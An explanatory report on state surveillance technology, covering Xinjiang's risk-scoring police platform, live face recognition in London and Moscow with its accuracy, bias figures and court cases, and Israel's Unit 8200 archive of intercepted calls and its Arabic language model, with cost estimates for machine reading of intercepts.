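Xinjiang's risk scores could also work without machine learning. Administrators often started a person at 100 points, Kang found, and deducted some for having a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old, or simply being Uyghur. In general form,

score = 100 − (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …)

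where each *x* is 1 if a factor applies and 0 if it does not, and each *w* is the number of points it costs. If every factor cost 10 points, a bearded Uyghur aged 30 would have 70 points left before anyone considered what he had done.

Officials choose the weights in a fixed-rule system, whereas a machine-learning system would estimate them from past cases. That would require records of which people had turned out to be dangerous, but Xinjiang's records mainly showed whom officials had detained. A model trained on those records would have learned to predict the officials' decisions, including those they made to fill a quota.

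The central system may have been more sophisticated than the app. Researchers linked to CETC and the Xinjiang police published a method for predicting a person's threat level from patterns of electricity use, and in 2017 CETC helped set up a laboratory in Urumqi for such research. Bulletin No. 14 mentions "weights" for different tags without explaining where they came from. No public evidence shows that learned predictions, rather than rules and list comparisons, selected most of the people officials interned.

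Despite its automation, the platform also depended on a very large number of human watchers. According to Kang, Xinjiang recruited nearly 100,000 officers and opened more than 7,000 police outposts. These officers and the 200,000 officials who visited homes amounted to about one person for every 86 inhabitants, compared with one full-time Stasi employee for every 180 East Germans. The comparison is rough because the visitors had other jobs.

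Even this workforce could not keep up with the checks. In 2019 an official told Human Rights Watch that he and his colleagues would never have finished if they had taken them seriously. When the system lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had been working in the fields, and if he said yes, they wrote that on the form. He also said that they had earlier arrested drunkards, lazy people and neighbours who argued, and accused them of extremism, to meet quotas.

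Officials wrote the criteria, set the quotas and decided whom to intern, so calling the system "AI-run" attributes their choices to a machine. It also lends support to the government's claim that its technology finds criminals "with precision". The platform did have great authority, however. Officers were told that "computers cannot lie", and Landasoft's engineers once had to rush out a fix for a software bug so that hundreds of people wrongly classed as high-risk could go free. Parida Qabylqai, a pharmacist whom the platform flagged for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan, told Kang that because her name was on its list, the authorities "didn't need to explain anything".

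The label is also misleading about what another government would need to copy the system. Advanced models are less important than a universal identity number, access to every agency's records and enough staff to visit people at home. Better AI could still make a difference by doing the work of those staff. The official who invented answers for his forms was a weak safeguard, and software that filled them in automatically would remove it.

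### What China and the United Nations say

The Chinese government describes its measures in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism and calls the camps vocational training centres. It has reported thousands of attacks there between 1990 and 2016, and says that from 2014 to early 2019 it arrested 12,995 terrorists and seized 2,052 explosive devices. According to WHYY's *Secret documents reveal how China mass detention camps work*, the Chinese embassy in London dismissed the China Cables in 2019 as "fabrication and fake news" and said there had been no terrorist incident for three years. The Xinjiang government told Kang that it respects privacy and does not target any ethnic group.

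Xinjiang has seen serious violence, including bombings at a market and a railway station in Urumqi in 2014. Even if attacks have stopped, no one can credit the platform in particular, because the authorities were also interning a large part of the population and filling the streets with police. The reasons for detention in the Aksu List are hard to reconcile with a system used mainly to find terrorists.

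The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), published its own assessment after asking for access to Xinjiang since 2018. It interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom said they had been detainees or staff in the region's facilities. It judged a number of the leaked documents highly likely to be authentic, but did not use any of them as the sole source for a finding. According to the International Service for Human Rights' explainer, *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*, the office found severe restrictions on a wide range of rights, with a discriminatory element, and concluded that these "may constitute international crimes, including crimes against humanity". China replied that the assessment "distorts China's laws and policies", according to WorldECR (2022), a trade journal on export controls.

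### American suppliers, and the platform since 2019

The Associated Press investigation found that much of the technology came from the United States. It began with emails and a database from Landasoft obtained by Yael Grauer, a freelance journalist. Reporters checked them against telephone numbers and public records, according to The Independent. Kang found that, besides the program Landasoft copied from IBM, Xinjiang's police systems relied on Oracle and Microsoft programs to run their servers and databases, and on cloud software from VMware, which Dell bought in 2016. Engineers said Chinese companies could supply the hardware, but nothing matched the foreign software for performance and compatibility.

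The companies that responded said they had complied with the law. IBM said it ended its relationship with Landasoft in 2014, has prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and has no record of i2 being sold to Xinjiang's police. Landasoft opened accounts with Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in 2018. Amazon said Landasoft used its services very little, and not for the software in the crackdown. The evidence that American products ran in these systems is strong, but it is less clear what each supplier knew, particularly when sales went through intermediaries. The flow of American products slowed considerably from 2019, after public outrage and US sanctions, and Chinese companies have since replaced some of them.

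The platform's uses had meanwhile spread beyond detention. Human Rights Watch found that officials used its data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to choose politically reliable people for a scheme that sends Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China. In January 2020 a procurement document showed that CETC was building a platform of the same name, for about $43 million, in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region with many Hui Muslims.

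More recent evidence is limited. In 2025 Kang reported that vast numbers of people in Xinjiang and Tibet still could not travel freely. Liu Yuliang, a former civil servant in Xinjiang who left China in 2024, said that cities throughout the country were copying the Xinjiang model. But the documents showing how the platform selects people date mostly from 2016 to 2019, so it is not publicly known whether the platform still relies on the same rules and the same large force of visiting officials in 2026.

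## Face recognition on the streets of London and Moscow

Xinjiang's police platform combined faces with dozens of other records. In London and Moscow, a match between a passer-by's face and a stored photograph can be enough on its own for the police to stop someone. Both cities use one-to-many search on live video. Their software works in much the same way, and the larger difference is in whom the police search for.

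### From a passing face to an alert

First, a neural network examines the video frame by frame and marks every face it finds. It may miss people who look down, wear a mask or walk behind someone taller. The software then aligns each face by locating the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth, then rotating and resizing the picture so that these points are always in the same places.

A second network converts the aligned picture into an embedding, often of 512 numbers. The system has already done the same with the watchlist photographs, many of which police took in custody. It compares the new embedding *a* with each stored embedding *b*, typically by calculating

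similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The formula multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by the lists' lengths. The result is close to 1 for two good photographs of the same person and much lower for most pairs of strangers. If the best match on the watchlist reaches the threshold, the system sends an alert with both pictures to an officer, who decides whether to approach the person.

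Manufacturers convert the similarity to scales of their own, so a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that two pictures show the same person. Nor can anyone compare it with a 0.6 from another company's product. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. ("LFR" is live facial recognition.)

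### How accurate the software is

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face recognition. In results that NEC announced in 2025, its algorithm had an error rate of 0.07% when searching still photographs of 12 million people. Street cameras produce worse pictures because people are moving and not posing for the camera.

Tony Mansfield of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested an earlier version of NEC's software for his *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023). About 400 volunteers walked past police cameras among members of the public. At a threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of those on its watchlist. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, it raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000, and with a watchlist of 1,000, for about one in 60,000.

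Error rates also differ between groups of people. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of NIST examined 189 algorithms in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019). In one-to-one checks, many algorithms had false match rates 10 to 100 times higher for some groups than for others. The rates were generally highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, lowest for Eastern Europeans, and higher for women than for men. Several Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs were part of the cause. Some one-to-many systems showed almost no difference between groups.

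The police apply the same threshold to everybody, which matters if the network has learned to distinguish one group's faces less well. That group's embeddings then lie closer together, so more pairs of strangers score above the threshold. Suppose a system wrongly flags one in 1,000 people from one group and ten in 1,000 from another. A stricter threshold might cut these rates to one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Far fewer people would be falsely matched, but the rate would still be ten times higher in the second group. A test with a few hundred volunteers might find no false matches in either group at that threshold, and so fail to reveal the difference.

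The Met claims that its software is unbiased. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, who study policing technology, note that the police rely on Mansfield's finding of no statistically significant differences at a threshold of 0.6. At lower thresholds, where there were more errors to count, black volunteers had more false matches. The test supports the claim that false matches are rare at 0.6, but it is weaker evidence that they are evenly spread across groups.

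A later NPL test, published in December 2025, showed much larger differences in other software, which British police use to search a national database for faces from CCTV or phones after a crime. At one of the lower settings, the false match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. For black women it was 9.9%. The Guardian reported that police chiefs had already raised the threshold because of the bias, then lowered it when forces complained of losing leads. Under the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. In November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised police a replacement from 2027, which it described as highly accurate and free of bias.

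### What London's cameras found

The Metropolitan Police usually runs live facial recognition from a van with cameras on the roof. Its latest annual report, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), covers September 2024 to September 2025. According to the report, the cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced just over 2,000 alerts in that period. 10 people were the subject of false alerts, and the deployments led to 962 arrests. The three million includes repeat scans, since a commuter who passes a van every week is counted each time.

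Officers also tried cameras fixed to lampposts at each end of Croydon's high street, in south London, for six months from October 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* gives the results. British Transport Police, a separate force that covers the railways, ran a trial at some of London's busiest stations. The results of that trial up to June 2026 are in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, the civil liberties group that brought the European case about bulk interception.

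| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 | about 3,100 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 1 | 173 | about 2,700 |
| Railway stations, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | none from a correct alert | – |

The Met's false alert rate of 0.0003% is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. For a person whom officers stop, the more relevant figure is the share of alerts that are wrong, which was about one in 200 that year. This is a great improvement on the Met's early trials. Fussey and Murray (2019), two University of Essex researchers who observed six of those trials, could verify only eight of 42 matches as correct.

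About one face in 1,500 belonged to someone on the list. That base rate is much higher than the one in 10,000 used in the earlier calculation, which helps to explain why so few alerts were wrong. The stations had no correct alerts, whereas at Croydon's rate 330,000 faces would have led to about 120 arrests. The transport police may have had a shorter or different watchlist, but their result shows that we can predict little about another place from the Met's figures.

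Ten false alerts are also far fewer than the 500 that three million faces would have produced at the rate of one in 6,000 from Mansfield's test. The Met therefore probably uses a stricter threshold than 0.6, which would miss more true matches.

### Eight out of ten

The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the 10 people the system wrongly flagged were black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant.

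Whether that is right depends on the ethnic mix of the people who walked past. Black people make up about 13.5% of London's population, but a larger share in Croydon and Lewisham, where the Met often deploys. If a quarter of passers-by were black and false alerts fell at random, the chance that eight or more of the ten would involve black people would be about one in 2,400. If 40% were black, it would be about one in 80. The result stops being significant at the usual 5% level only if nearly half the passers-by were black. Ten alerts are too few to measure the size of a difference well, but they can still be strong evidence that one exists.

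The makeup of the watchlist may also contribute to racial disparities in false alerts. False matches usually occur between people who look alike, so a watchlist with many black men on it will produce more false alerts for black male passers-by, even if the software works equally well for every group.

### What the totals leave out

Nobody knows how many of the 962 people the police would have caught anyway. The Met argues that it would have spent much more officer time looking for them, and some cases support this. One woman arrested in Croydon had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years. But officers could have found others at home or at their next court date. A force could measure how many arrests the cameras add by switching them on on randomly chosen days, keeping the same officers on duty when they are off, and comparing the arrests.

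The crime figures have a similar weakness. The Met reported that crime in the pilot area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and violence against women and girls by 21%, but it announced no comparison with similar areas that had no cameras. It had also chosen Croydon because crime there was high, and unusually high figures often fall without any intervention. One arrest every 35 minutes implies that the cameras ran for about 100 hours in six months, or roughly 2% of the time. Arresting wanted people may reduce crime after the cameras are switched off, but extra officers were also on the high street while the cameras were running.

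Missed matches are even harder to count. The Met makes a new watchlist no more than 24 hours before each deployment and deletes it immediately afterwards. Deleting the list protects the people on it, but Oswald and colleagues point out that it also prevents independent researchers from checking how officers compiled it or whether the cameras missed anyone. They cite evidence from the Equality and Human Rights Commission that deployments identified on average 0.06% of the people on the watchlist. That would be about ten people on a list of 17,000, the size given in Statement's *London Expands Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). Most of the others were probably nowhere near the cameras, so the low figure is not an error rate.

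A correct alert does not always mean that the police want to arrest someone. Big Brother Watch (2025) stressed that most people flagged in the annual report were not wanted for arrest. Watchlists include people who are free but subject to court orders, and officers use the alerts to check whether they are complying. In Lewisham, the cameras picked out a registered sex offender who turned out to be using a private browser that his order prohibited, and he received a 20-month sentence. According to the Home Office, police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven. Supporters may see this as useful supervision, but police found no breach by the other 79, who were stopped on their way to the festival.

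### The case for the cameras and the case against

Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on live face recognition, argues that it finds dangerous people quickly and lets the force use its officers where they matter most. The police also point out that if a face matches nobody, the system deletes its biometric data immediately. The Met has never arrested anyone because of a false live alert. Its annual report counts ten people who were wrongly flagged. Four were not stopped, and the other six spoke to officers for less than five minutes.

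Big Brother Watch objects to errors, but its main complaint is that the police check the face of everyone who passes, without any reason to suspect them, to find a few wanted people. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports the group's warning that this could normalise mass surveillance in public. False alerts are now so rare that this objection has become harder for the police to answer than the one about errors. Deleting the data limits what the police can later learn about passers-by, but their faces have already been checked.

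Both sides cite public opinion. The Met says 85% of Londoners back the technology, though the survey asked about using it to find serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people who pose a risk to themselves. Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*, reports later polling in which most Londoners had concerns, including about errors, racial bias and privacy. The two findings are compatible, since a person can easily support these uses and still have concerns.

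London police are using face recognition more. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) reports 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026, more than half the previous annual figure. On 16 May the Met used live recognition in a protest operation for the first time, at a march organised by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. Police Professional's *MPS to deploy facial recognition at protests for first time* (2026) describes an operation with about 4,000 officers on a day with two large demonstrations and a cup final. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), the Met planned to install static cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of the year.

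### Bridges, and then Thompson and Carlo

No British statute deals specifically with live face recognition, so the courts have had to decide whether general police powers and the forces' own policies are enough. The first case came from Wales, where cameras had scanned Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, while he was Christmas shopping in 2017 and again at a protest against an arms fair in 2018.

The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in August 2020. South Wales Police had left its officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, which breached the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The force had also carried out an inadequate data protection assessment and done too little to check whether the software was biased. But the judges considered the two deployments proportionate and did not rule out police use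 of the technology. Other forces could therefore continue using it if they wrote stricter rules.

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo challenged the Met's rules. Thompson, a black community worker, was passing a deployment near London Bridge in February 2024 when the system matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped him and asked him to prove his identity. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. Brothers are hard to tell apart, both for any recognition system and for the officers who check its alerts. Thompson was not arrested, which is consistent with the Met's statement that it has arrested nobody on a false alert.

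Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that face recognition at protests would discourage people from attending. The two claimants accepted that the police have the power to use the cameras, but argued that the Met's policy of September 2024 still gave officers too much freedom to decide where, why and against whom to use them.

The court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy allows live recognition at crime hotspots or places linked to missing people, in protective security operations such as those at major events, and where intelligence suggests that a particular wanted person is likely to be present. The policy also sets criteria for the watchlist and requires officers to obtain senior authorisation and assess whether each deployment is proportionate, including its effect on protest.

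One dispute concerned the meaning of "operational experience", which the Met may use alongside crime data to identify a hotspot. The claimants thought the phrase let officers rely on instinct. The judges read it as the accumulated, evidence-based experience of the whole force, and saw no necessary link between crowded places and hotspots.

The judgment settles less than either side's reaction might suggest. The judges did not consider how well the technology works, and the claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate or breached equality law. The Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, welcomed the ruling as "a significant and important victory for public safety" in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. Starkey (2026) reports in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that Thompson and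 Carlo planned to appeal.

### Handheld searches and the planned law

In November 2026 the Met announced that 100 officers were trying out face recognition on handheld devices. The officer photographs someone with a phone app, which compares the face with police databases. US immigration agents use a similar app, Mobile Fortify. Officers use the handheld app to try to identify a particular person they have picked out, while the vans scan everyone for people on a fixed list.

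The trial had become public in February, when the mayor, Sadiq Khan, answered questions from Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly. The London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026) notes that the Met was still denying on its website at the time that it used such technology. Computer Weekly reported that Khan defended the technology by arguing that officers could check someone's identity in the street instead of arresting them and taking them to a police station. The six-month trial had a budget of about £763,000.

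A quick photograph is clearly better for someone whom officers would otherwise have arrested, but officers may also photograph people they would have let go. Big Brother Watch (2026) points out that people in Britain generally don't have to identify themselves to the police. The group found that black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of uses of the technology in South Wales but only 7% of the population. This shows that officers used it unevenly, though a comparison with the people they stopped for other reasons would show whether the app made the imbalance worse.

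Two weeks before that criticism, on 4 November, the Home Office announced a law on police face recognition. The law would require police to use the technology proportionately and be led by intelligence. An independent watchdog would oversee this and other police technologies, and could ask a court for an injunction against a force that broke the rules. The software would have to pass independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. The government also promised one legal code of practice for police and another for shops and other businesses.

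The injunction would be a real change, because until now private citizens have had to bring the cases themselves. The rule on where police may use the cameras sounds weaker. Officers would have to believe that wanted people "could be present in an area", which could describe almost any busy street in a city of nine million. The Met's existing policy is stricter in one of its three situations, where the person must be likely to be there. Much will depend on the wording of the code.

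The announcement did not itself change the law, and the same government had already paid £11 million to triple the number of recognition vans in England and Wales. Big Brother Watch wants forces to halt new deployments until Parliament has legislated. Garbett (2026) goes further in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, urging Londoners to tell the government that they do not want the technology on their streets at all.

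### Moscow's cameras and the protesters

Moscow added face recognition to an existing network of cameras at the entrances to blocks of flats, in courtyards, on streets and in the metro. The network had roughly 200,000 cameras by the early 2020s. The city began using face recognition across it in 2020, with software from the Russian company NtechLab and others, and installed a system called Sfera in the metro the same year. Police can use the installed cameras instead of bringing a van. They can also search stored footage for a face, including that of someone who was of no interest to them when it was recorded.

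Moscow presents its cameras as a tool against ordinary crime, and they certainly help police find thieves and missing people. But Lena Masri (2023) of the news agency Reuters reviewed court records from more than 2,000 cases and found that face recognition had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Police detained most of them in 2021, after demonstrations against the government. At a Moscow rally that April in support of the imprisoned opposition leader Alexei Navalny, officers arrested relatively few people on the spot, but they went to participants' homes in the following days.

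After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, police increasingly detained people before they could protest. Masri interviewed more than two dozen detainees, and OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political arrests, documented 141 preventive detentions involving face recognition that year. On 12 June, a public holiday, officers stopped dozens of activists and journalists in the metro. Police released many of them without charge after a few hours at a station, by which time any protest would have been over.

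Police could keep searching for someone long after a demonstration. WIRED's *Inside Safe City, Moscow's AI Surveillance Dystopia* (Masha Borak, 2023) describes how police stopped Sergey Vyborov, 49, on his way to his daughter's birthday. They told him that Sfera was tracking him because he had taken part in unauthorised rallies. The software had identified him correctly, and the harm, as in Xinjiang, came from the reason police were looking for him.

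Delhi's police have also used face recognition on a crowd. They had acquired the software to find missing children, but in December 2019 they used it to screen people at a rally by India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, against faces from their videos of earlier protests, The Indian Express reported.

Some Moscow matches were also wrong. In February 2023 police arrested Alexander Tsvetkov, a hydrologist, at Domodedovo airport after software reported a 55% resemblance between his face and a sketch of a suspect in murders committed two decades earlier. Colleagues said he had been on a scientific expedition at the time of the killings. He spent about ten months in custody before his release. A low threshold will always produce candidates, particularly when the source is a drawing, and a careful investigator would have treated this match as a weak lead.

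### Glukhin v. Russia

The European Court of Human Rights gave its first judgment on police face recognition in July 2023, in the case of Nikolay Glukhin. In August 2019 Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester who was facing up to five years in prison. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram. A week later they arrested him in the metro, and he said officers told him that the cameras had recognised him. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for holding a one-man demonstration with a "quickly assembled object" without notifying the authorities.

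Glukhin could not prove that police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use or tell him about it. The judges accepted that police had used it because they had identified him from pictures that did not name him, there was no other convincing explanation of how they found him so quickly, and the government did not clearly deny it. This reasoning matters beyond Russia because, without it, people could not win such cases when police keep their use of face recognition secret.

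The court ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. It considered live recognition especially intrusive and said its use required the highest level of justification. A peaceful protest that endangered nobody did not come close to justifying it. The judges accepted that states may use modern methods against serious crime and terrorism, and they did not ban the technology. They awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages, but Russia had left the Convention system in September 2022 and had already passed a law against carrying out the court's newer judgments.

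### Asking questions of video

Face recognition can find only people whose photographs the police already have. Newer software lets an officer describe a person or an event instead, such as the handover of a bag in the example Schneier on Security relayed. It converts pictures and text into embeddings, lists of numbers that can be compared with each other. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, established the method by training on 400 million images with captions. It used one network to produce embeddings for the pictures and a second to produce embeddings for the captions. Training moved each picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions, until a photograph of a red van lay near the words "a red van".

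The software cuts video into frames or short clips and stores an embedding for each. When an officer enters a question, it converts the question into an embedding and ranks the clips by similarity. In newer products, a language model that also accepts images can use the top-ranked clips to answer a further question and write a description. Computing the video embeddings is slow but happens only once, when the footage arrives, so each new question takes seconds.

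This makes it possible to follow someone by their coat, rucksack or bicycle when their face is covered. Officers can check a face match against an identity document, but a search for someone "acting suspiciously" has no correct answer to check. The system also always ranks something first, even if nothing suspicious happened. An exchange of bags may be a drug sale or a couple sharing the shopping. Such a system is also harder to test for bias, because officers could type in almost anything, including a description of an ethnic group.

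Rowley plans to have AI analyse London's CCTV footage, according to SC Media. This kind of search needs no watchlist, so rules that depend on one would not fit it. The Home Office intends its new watchdog to cover future technologies too, and that wider remit may matter more than the rules on face recognition.

### Watchlist, remedy and published data

London's Metropolitan Police may look only for people who meet published criteria, and it deletes each watchlist after use. But the force wrote those criteria itself and can rewrite them until Parliament acts. Moscow publishes no comparable rules. Its searches have included peaceful protesters, and in 2023 the city's military commissar said that officials would use the cameras to find men avoiding conscription. Moscow has also controlled access to the system poorly. In 2020 Anna Kuznetsova, a digital rights volunteer, paid an online seller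 about 16,000 roubles and received a list of places where the cameras had recorded her face.

Anyone the Met wrongly stops can complain, sue or challenge the policy, as Thompson did. He lost, but the force had to explain its rules and the judges published their reasons. Alyona Popova, a Russian activist, asked a Moscow court in 2019 to declare the city's face recognition unlawful. The court rejected her claim, and a second attempt also failed. People in Glukhin's position can no longer take new incidents to the European Court of Human Rights.

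The Met's figures on scans, false alerts and arrests have gaps, but they are detailed enough for its critics to use against it. Moscow's officials publicise successful arrests but not the number of false alerts. Masri therefore had to work from court files, which cover only people who were prosecuted and so leave out anyone held for an afternoon and released without charge.

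## Israel's Unit 8200 and the sorting of intercepted calls and messages

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to the NSA. It built an archive of Palestinians' phone calls that it can search after the fact, as Moscow's police do with stored footage. In 2025, the Guardian published joint investigations with +972 Magazine, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. The investigations covered the archive and a language model that the unit was training on intercepted Arabic.

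### From suspects' calls to everyone's

+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, published in August 2025, traces the archive to a wave of stabbings ten years earlier. Many of the attackers were teenagers unknown to the security services, so a list of suspects was little help. Yossi Sariel, then an army intelligence officer, responded by "tracking everyone, all the time", according to an officer who served under him.

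The unit's own servers had room for the calls of only tens of thousands of people, whom it considered suspects. Sariel took command in 2021 and met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, late that year. Engineers from both organisations then built a separate area for the unit within Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where it could store the calls of millions of people. In effect, the unit moved from targeted to bulk collection, at least in what it stored.

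Several Israeli sources said the project's goal was "a million calls an hour". The Stasi's office in Karl-Marx-Stadt took nine months to tap fewer than half a million calls. A million calls an hour, around the clock, would be about four a day for each of the roughly 5.5 million Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, which is probably close to all the calls they make.

Leaked Microsoft documents suggest that its Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025. Reporters equated this with about 200 million hours of audio. Their conversion implies about 128 kilobits per second, twice the rate of a standard digital phone line, so the same space could hold twice as much speech at phone-line quality. But dozens of Israeli army units buy cloud services from Microsoft, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the data belongs to Unit 8200. The 200 million hours is therefore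 a measure of storage size rather than a count of recordings.

Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and that the archive often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. An officer who had recently served in the West Bank said that when the army needs to arrest someone and lacks a good enough reason, the archive "is where they find the excuse". Several sources insisted that the archive had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

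No published figures show how many attacks the archive helped to prevent. It gave no effective warning of Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023, more than a year after the engineers started work. That failure is only weak evidence against the archive's usefulness, because the army became more enthusiastic about storing calls from Gaza after the attack.

### A model trained on spoken Arabic

Unit 8200 already had software that rated Palestinians' text messages by how dangerous they seemed when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The army then set up a team to see what newer models could do. In a public lecture in Tel Aviv in 2024, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, recalled the mood: "Wow, now we'll replace all intelligence officers with [AI] agents."

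According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, published in March 2025, the team soon ran into two problems. OpenAI refused to let the unit install its model on an internal system cut off from other networks, although the army later bought access to OpenAI's technology through Azure. Existing models also handled only the standard Arabic of newspapers and official speech, not the dialects people use on the phone.

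The unit therefore decided to train its own model, with help from reservists who worked at technology companies. One source said the training material contained 100 billion words of Arabic, some of it from surveillance. The Jerusalem Post reported that it included both Lebanese and Palestinian dialects. Few transcripts of private conversations are on the internet, so even a call telling someone to come outside the school was useful as an example of how people talk. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the army was using the private lives of people it did not suspect to build a tool for finding suspects.

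The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and it is unclear whether the army has used it. By then the army was already using smaller language models to transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and sort them. One searched for words that indicated "troublemaking". The army also used such models to predict who might throw stones at soldiers during a raid.

### Documents and unnamed sources

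The two investigations combine leaked papers, one public lecture and interviews with people who could not give their names.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on Dutch servers | Leaked Microsoft documents |
| Microsoft expected hundreds of millions of dollars from the unit over five years | Leaked Microsoft documents |
| A goal of "a million calls an hour" | Several unnamed Israeli sources |
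| Use of the archive in planning airstrikes | Three unnamed intelligence sources |
| A language model for spoken Arabic | Sayedoff's lecture and three unnamed sources |
| 100 billion words of training text | One unnamed source |

The evidence is strongest for the model's existence and the amount of military data on Dutch servers. Claims about what the army did with the recordings rely on testimony, though several of the sources had worked in the unit and some spoke in favour of the project.

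After the August article, the army said it had never worked with Microsoft on storing or processing data. That is hard to reconcile with a company statement from three months earlier (Microsoft, 2025), which lists AI translation and Azure, the cloud platform that includes storage, among the products Microsoft sells to Israel's defence ministry.

### From a recording to an answer

No public document describes the unit's software in detail, but systems that answer questions about a large collection of calls and messages usually follow the same steps. Speech-to-text software transcribes each call in Arabic, and a language model translates the text. The model then labels the text by estimating how well it fits each category in a list, such as "family", "money" or "threat". Texts that score above a threshold for "threat" go to an analyst.

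Retrieval works as it does in the newer video searches, but with passages of perhaps a few hundred words instead of clips. If an analyst asks whether Khaled has met Samir since June, the software fetches, say, the 20 passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It gives the question and those passages to the language model, which writes an answer. Ori Goshen co-founded the Israeli company AI21 Labs, some of whose employees worked on the army's model as reservists. He considers this ability to draw on scattered records the main benefit.

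Each step can introduce errors. A word-for-word translation would turn a common Levantine Arabic endearment, which a parent might say to a child, into "may you bury me". In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian building worker after Facebook's software mistranslated his caption "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them", Haaretz reported. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post.

Sarcasm is harder still because it often depends on tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out. A man who says he will blow up a checkpoint after waiting there for three hours is probably complaining. One officer told the reporters he was reassured that the system picks up anyone who says "I want to become a martyr". It would presumably also pick up people who say it in grief or as a boast, and miss an attacker who says nothing on the phone.

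A model that answers questions from retrieved passages can invent links. As with video, the search returns something even if nothing answers the question. If two passages mention an "Abu Ahmad" ("father of Ahmad", a very common way to address a man), the model may treat two strangers as one person and report a meeting that never happened. Goshen and Campbell both warned of such errors, and Campbell pointed to research suggesting that people tend to trust a tool more if they did not build it.

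Small error rates also compound. If each of the five steps is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

Attaching the original recording to every answer would let a linguist check the answer against it, but in the West Bank the software has made it easier to bypass linguists. Commanders can read the intercepts in Hebrew without knowing Arabic or going through the unit's language centres, and choose whom to arrest from a growing list. "Sometimes it's just a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month," one source said.

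Intelligence sources told the reporters that accuracy was not the most pressing problem in the West Bank. A vague suspicion is often enough there for administrative detention, a renewable six-month prison term without charge or trial. With a standard that low, even a model that makes no mistakes can be used to find grounds for detaining almost anyone. The army replied only that professionals rigorously supervise its tools to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

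### What it costs to read everything

A hypothetical example shows why an agency would accept such errors. Suppose two million people each produce 2,000 words a day in calls and messages, or 4 billion words in total. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours without a break gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would take about 33,000 analysts. At $100 a day each, they would cost $3.3 million a day.

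AI companies charge for language models by the token. If each Arabic word takes two tokens, the model would read 8 billion tokens a day. If it writes one word of labels and summary for every 20 it reads, it would write another 400 million. OpenAI released GPT-5 nano, a small model, in August 2025 at $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, so a day's reading would cost $400 and the writing $160. With Anthropic's more capable Claude Haiku 4.5, released that October at $1 and $5, the total would be $10,000.

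| Method | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| 33,000 analysts at $100 each | $3.3 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $10,000 |
| GPT-5 nano | $560 |

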